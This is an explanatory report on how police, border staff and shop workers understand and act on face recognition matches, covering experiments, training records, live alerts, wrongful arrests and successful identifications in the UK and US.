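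The lesson therefore has to identify pictures on which the system is worse than the operator, or bad enough that the operator should seek other evidence. A list of known weaknesses could do harm if it encouraged operators to overrule a system that was still much better than they were.

None of these experiments compared people who had learned a system's typical failures with people who knew only its average accuracy. Estévez Almenzar's practice phase comes closest, but it let people infer how good a system was without teaching them which photographs it handled badly. Such teaching might achieve little, because people can miss even easy errors, as they did in the last experiment by Carragher and Hancock.

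Some lessons would probably still apply after a change of algorithm. Any system can make mistakes with an extremely blurred picture or identical twins, and a reviewer should be careful with a borderline result on any product. Lessons about particular scores or errors would not apply, because a new system may use a different score scale and threshold, and commercial algorithms differ in which strangers they mistake for one another. An operator who had learned that scores near 60 per cent were doubtful on the old system could be badly wrong about the new one.

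Estévez Almenzar tested what happens when a system changes during a task. In one version, the accuracy of the advice on easy pairs fell from 95 to 50 and then 5 per cent. At each change, some people received a notice that the next suggestions would come from a different machine, but not whether it was better or worse. Seeing the advice lowered their accuracy by one percentage point, compared with four points for people who received no notice. Estévez Almenzar concludes that a simple notice can reduce over-reliance.

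With 20 people in each group, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance, and the notice had no clear effect with hard pairs. It also didn't help people benefit from a system that improved from 5 to 95 per cent. Real software updates usually make a system more accurate, so a notice that only made operators more suspicious could lead them to reject better advice. It would be more useful to tell them which errors the update had fixed, which remained, and whether the scores still meant the same thing.

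## What operators know and do at work

Hardly anyone has tested what police officers know about the face recognition systems they use. The best evidence is a Home Office survey of 779 Police National Database users, published in 2026 alongside an official inspection of searches made after a crime. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. A match does not meet that requirement. It is only a lead, and investigators need other evidence before they act on it.

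Unlike most survey questions about face recognition, the question had a correct answer, but it tested knowledge of the law. An officer could get it right without knowing that when the wanted person isn't in the database, a search can return a stranger who looks convincingly like them. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Nearly two thirds of respondents couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year, though some may have had training and forgotten it.

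The inspection also covered the investigators who receive the search results. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that investigators didn't always get the training they needed to understand what the technology can and can't do. Experienced investigators generally knew its limits, but some others didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches. The inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately.

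Some American officers have made the same mistake. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a media investigation in which officers called an unverified result a "100% match". Critics of the police can misunderstand the output too. Responding to the inspection, a legal officer at Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, complained that officers were treating "a probability score" as evidence, but a similarity score isn't a probability.

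No comparable survey of border or passport staff has been found. White and colleagues studied passport officers who used face recognition software every day, but tested how well the officers picked faces from its lists, not what they knew about it.

### Training records

There is more evidence about who has taken a course. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies. Between October 2019 and March 2022, six of them made about 63,000 searches with commercial or non-profit services, and they required no training in face recognition for roughly 60,000 of those searches. The true total was higher, because the FBI couldn't account for all its searches and the seventh agency, Customs and Border Protection, had no count.

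The table shows the position in April 2023. Clearview AI is a company that searches billions of photographs.

| Agency | Rule on training | What the course covered |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations | Required from 2021 | 3½ hours on policy, limitations and common errors, and one hour on using Clearview |
| Marshals Service | Required from February 2023 | About four hours with Clearview on using the service and interpreting its results |
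| FBI | Recommended to some staff | 24 hours on interpreting results and comparing facial features |
| Customs and Border Protection | No requirement | General privacy training only |
| ATF (firearms), DEA (drugs) and Secret Service | No requirement, but had stopped using the services | – |

Some people used face recognition without finishing the training their agency required. At Homeland Security Investigations, 15 of the 106 people who used Clearview in roughly the first year of the requirement hadn't finished their training. They made 569 searches, an average of 38 each, compared with 23 for trained staff. At the FBI, where training was optional, 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed the training. Headquarters officials at the ATF, the DEA and the Secret Service hadn't known that staff were using free trial accounts.

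These records show missing training, but they don't measure knowledge. An agent who skipped the course may have compared faces for years, and those who attended may have learned mainly how to operate the software. The GAO didn't test either group or check whether the untrained staff made more mistakes.

The source of the training also matters. A promotional page for Clearview on Police1, a news site for American officers, says the software found the correct match 99.85 per cent of the time among 12 million photographs. That figure leaves out false matches, as does the 99 per cent quoted for the Police National Database.

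Federal practice has since improved. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023, and by January 2026 the GAO had closed all its recommendations on training. The three recommendations still open concern privacy.

In England and Wales, each police force must audit 1 per cent of its searches. LBC reports that two of the 43 forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none. Most forces therefore can't show that anyone is checking how their officers use the system.

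The data protection regulator also found gaps when it audited five police forces. It called for better training and for staff to understand their responsibilities (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). One of the five, Greater Manchester Police, had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined who should do what (Biometric Update, *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*). The regulator was more satisfied with how forces used live cameras.

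### How officers treat live alerts

Officers had good reason to doubt early live systems. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, the system produced 2,470 alerts, of which only 173 were correct.

In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers decide what to do with alerts. Their 2019 report on six of the Metropolitan Police's trials counted 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched.

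If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers caught slightly more than half of the 30 false alerts before stopping the person flagged. But nobody checked the identity of the people they let pass, so some of them may have been wanted. The numbers are small, and officers may have behaved differently than usual because researchers were watching the trial.

Alerts are now far more reliable. The Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people using live cameras between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The force counted ten false alerts that year among more than three million faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99 per cent or more of alerts were correct. Essex Police, which uses a different supplier, reported one false match in 383,000 scans.

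Most face recognition alerts in Cardiff in 2017 were wrong, but nearly all alerts in London today are right. The danger now is that officers will stop expecting errors. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the case of Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner who took the Metropolitan Police to court after officers stopped him, questioned him for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. The force's lawyer told the court that misidentification was "a vanishingly small problem". That may be true of the overall rate, but it doesn't help an officer decide whether a particular alert is wrong.

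### Arrests of the wrong person

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Liberty Investigates obtained documents, described in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, showing that Thames Valley Police had used face recognition software to match him with CCTV footage of the burglar. His photograph was in the national database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. The article doesn't give his similarity score or his position among the candidates.

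Police who used the system had received warnings about it. Under national police guidance, a match is intelligence, not proof. A month before the arrest, the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* reported that police had reissued training and guidance to all trained users to make sure the algorithm didn't decide matters by itself. After the arrest, Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the software was a known "wider issue". It isn't clear what the officers on this case had read or remembered.

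People did check the match. Under the normal procedure, a trained operator reviews the faces the software returns, and an investigating officer then makes further checks. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software may have led to the arrest, but denied racial profiling on the grounds that its officers had compared the images themselves.

Plenty of evidence counted against the match. Choudhury's solicitor, in Gould (2026), *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, points to the distance, his client's lack of convictions, and a custody photograph taken more than four years before the crime. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the burglar looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. He also offered proof of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian report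 based on the Guardian's. Police still held him for about ten hours. He says the officers laughed when they finally showed him the picture and he asked whether it looked like him. Choudhury and his solicitor are seeking compensation, so they have an interest in making the police look careless, but the distance and the age of the photograph are facts.

The officers' visual check was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A search of the national database selects lookalikes, so an officer who then notices a resemblance hasn't found independent evidence. Checking Choudhury's whereabouts on the day would have provided some, and a call to his employer might have settled the matter without an arrest.

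South Wales Police made a different mistake when officers wrongly arrested a Black man for stalking, although he was only 32nd in the software's list of suggested matches. The force apologised for its service and, in November 2025, paid him damages. The officers weren't simply following the software's first suggestion, so somebody must have picked him from the list. A long list can put an innocent person in front of an investigator even when the software ranks that person low. Wilding doesn't report what the officers had learned about such lists or what other evidence they had.

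An American case suggests that a correct rule isn't enough either. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He is suing the detective for allegedly relying on a face recognition match alone. According to his complaint, the department's policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026, holding that the US constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. The court hasn't yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone.

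### False alerts in shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system alerted staff when a customer seemed to match someone on the company's list, and staff confronted the customer or told them to leave. In one store they searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The Federation of American Scientists blames poor training and low-quality pictures, among other things, and notes that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

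The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Rite Aid of failing to train staff adequately or warn them that its face recognition system could produce false matches. If the accusation is true, this is the clearest case of staff acting without basic knowledge of the system. They had to judge each alert on the spot, often with little more than a poor picture. According to the commission, the system had flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. The company could see this evidence against the matches, but a shop assistant who saw one alert couldn't. The commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

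Knowing a system's advertised accuracy wouldn't necessarily have helped, because, as with street cameras, staff can't tell from it how likely a particular alert is to be wrong. International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's suspended face recognition at a London supermarket in August 2026 after staff wrongly accused a customer of shoplifting and made him leave, even though the system's claimed accuracy was 99.98 per cent.

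### Ignorance, bad pictures and haste

Wrongful arrests happen partly because police trust computers too much, and people often cite the arrests as proof of this. But the cases involve several problems, and better knowledge of the software would solve only some of them.

A better understanding of face recognition's limits might have helped Christopher Gatlin, an American who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Anyone who understood how unreliable such a search is should have given the result very little weight. British police make similar mistakes. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of facial recognition arrest risks* reports that inspectors found officers had uploaded blurred photographs and pictures containing several faces. Some officers may not have known that this makes false matches more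 likely, while others may have had no better picture and searched anyway.

Other mistakes had little to do with understanding the software. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours on suspicion of carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The investigators either didn't compare her with the footage or ignored what they saw.

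Weak procedure can also make a false match seem corroborated. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some officers have made suggestive remarks that led witnesses to confirm the software's match. A witness who saw the offender only briefly may well pick out a lookalike, especially after a hint from the police. The officer then seems to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

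Many officers receive only a vague instruction to corroborate a match. ASIS International's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies* describes a review by Clare Garvie, who found that few, if any, American police policies or training materials specified how much corroboration was enough or how independent of the match it had to be. An officer trained under such a policy could sincerely believe that a second look at the photograph was enough.

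British officers have also been under pressure to use the technology more. In 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" searches of this kind and recommended that they search any available images before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The inspectorate praised the forces that searched most. A year later, it warned that some officers relied on the results too heavily. Police can search often and still check each match properly, but the number of searches has grown fast. Wilding reports that it rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, and then to 85,000 in 2022 after a software upgrade. It is now more than 300,000 a year. Police also successfully resisted a stricter threshold that would have given them fewer leads.

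This pressure means that more matches reach investigators with little training, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the arrests described here.

### Identifications that worked

Police have many examples of successful identifications, and the best of them show officers using a match properly. In Philadelphia, federal investigators ran a face recognition search on footage of a person suspected of setting fire to a police vehicle. One possible match led to a social media profile, which listed a phone number and showed that its owner had been in the city that day. The investigators then got a warrant for the phone's location data, which placed the suspect at the scene. Unlike a second look at the picture, this evidence was independent of the face match. ATF officials told the GAO that the suspect confessed.

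In another case, investigators extracted a suspect's face from images of child sexual abuse and used face recognition software to trace it to a public social media profile. Together with other enquiries, this led them to a man who pleaded guilty and received a 35-year sentence. They might never have found him without the software.

Live cameras can also be useful when an alert only prompts officers to talk to someone. In the UK, they have flagged registered sex offenders, and officers then stopped them to check that they were complying with their conditions. Police arrested more than 100 for breaches. The HMICFRS inspectors also concluded that searches after a crime can be valuable, partly because police no longer need to publish so many suspects' pictures in the media.

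It is harder to measure how much the software adds to ordinary police work. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Face recognition software accounted for 2,126 of these, or about 20 per cent. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's unit of people with an exceptional memory for faces, told the New Statesman (*Who polices policing AI?*, 2026) that the money would be better spent on staff. But the figures don't show how many of the 2,126 suspects a person would have recognised anyway, or how many hours each method took.

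The force's comparison is incomplete too. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads its work on face recognition, told the High Court that traditional methods cost 53.9 per cent more per arrest than face recognition, based on officers' hours. The calculation left out the cost of the technology and the type of offence. The inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show clearly that face recognition searches after a crime had improved their performance.

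### What the records leave out

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. That number can't be turned into an error rate, because a mistake usually becomes public only if the person learns that face recognition was involved and then finds a lawyer or journalist. Choudhury found out a week after his arrest, when he complained. A person who is questioned for ten minutes and released may never learn that face recognition was involved.

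The New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it. If 1 per cent of those had been mistakes, about 29 people would have been wrongly arrested, about three times the nine cases known nationwide. The true share could be much lower or higher. The UK government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live face recognition.

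The opposite mistake is even harder to find. When an operator rejects everyone on a list that contains the right person, the case stays unsolved and nobody complains. The records therefore make over-reliance look like the main problem, even though volunteers in most experiments with good systems lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Operators might do the same, but the available records don't show whether they do.

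In many cases, investigators never establish who the person in a picture was. An arrest doesn't prove that a match was correct, and prosecutors may drop charges for reasons other than a wrong match. The Metropolitan Police's 10,431 "identified" images are those where somebody has put a name to the face, which doesn't prove that the name is right.

Better logs could fill some of these gaps. The government log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* has separate columns for correct and incorrect alerts, and for how often officers intervened after each kind. With enough alerts, these columns would show how often officers stopped the wrong person and how often they didn't act on a correct alert, though in some of those cases they might have lost the person in a crowd. But the deployments it covers, at the port of Holyhead, produced no alerts. In one of them, the system compared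 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people over three days. The log can't show whether the system missed people on the list or none of them passed by.

### What operators must be taught

No comprehensive law governs face recognition in England and Wales, but general laws on data protection, human rights and equality apply to all police use of it. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, has national guidance on live cameras, and individual forces add their own policies. For searches after a crime, some forces have no policy of their own and rely on limited national guidance.

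Operators must have training and a licence to search the Police National Database. Biometric Update reports that guidance and training exist mostly for these operators. The investigators who receive the matches, and who may decide to arrest somebody, often get much less. The HMICFRS inspectors therefore recommended clear national standards and better training, especially for investigators.

American federal law is no stricter. When the GAO reported in 2023, no federal law or regulation required specific training for staff at the departments of Justice and Homeland Security who used face recognition in criminal investigations. A scientific working group had written training standards, but agencies did not have to follow them. The FBI's December 2023 policy requires the bureau's training to follow that group's guidance.

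The UK government plans a specific law on police use of face recognition, with a new code of practice and a regulator that could suspend deployments. Police would also have to show through independent tests that their software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update. Those tests don't measure whether investigators know that a match needs independent corroboration, so it matters whether the code also sets a standard for the people who act on matches.
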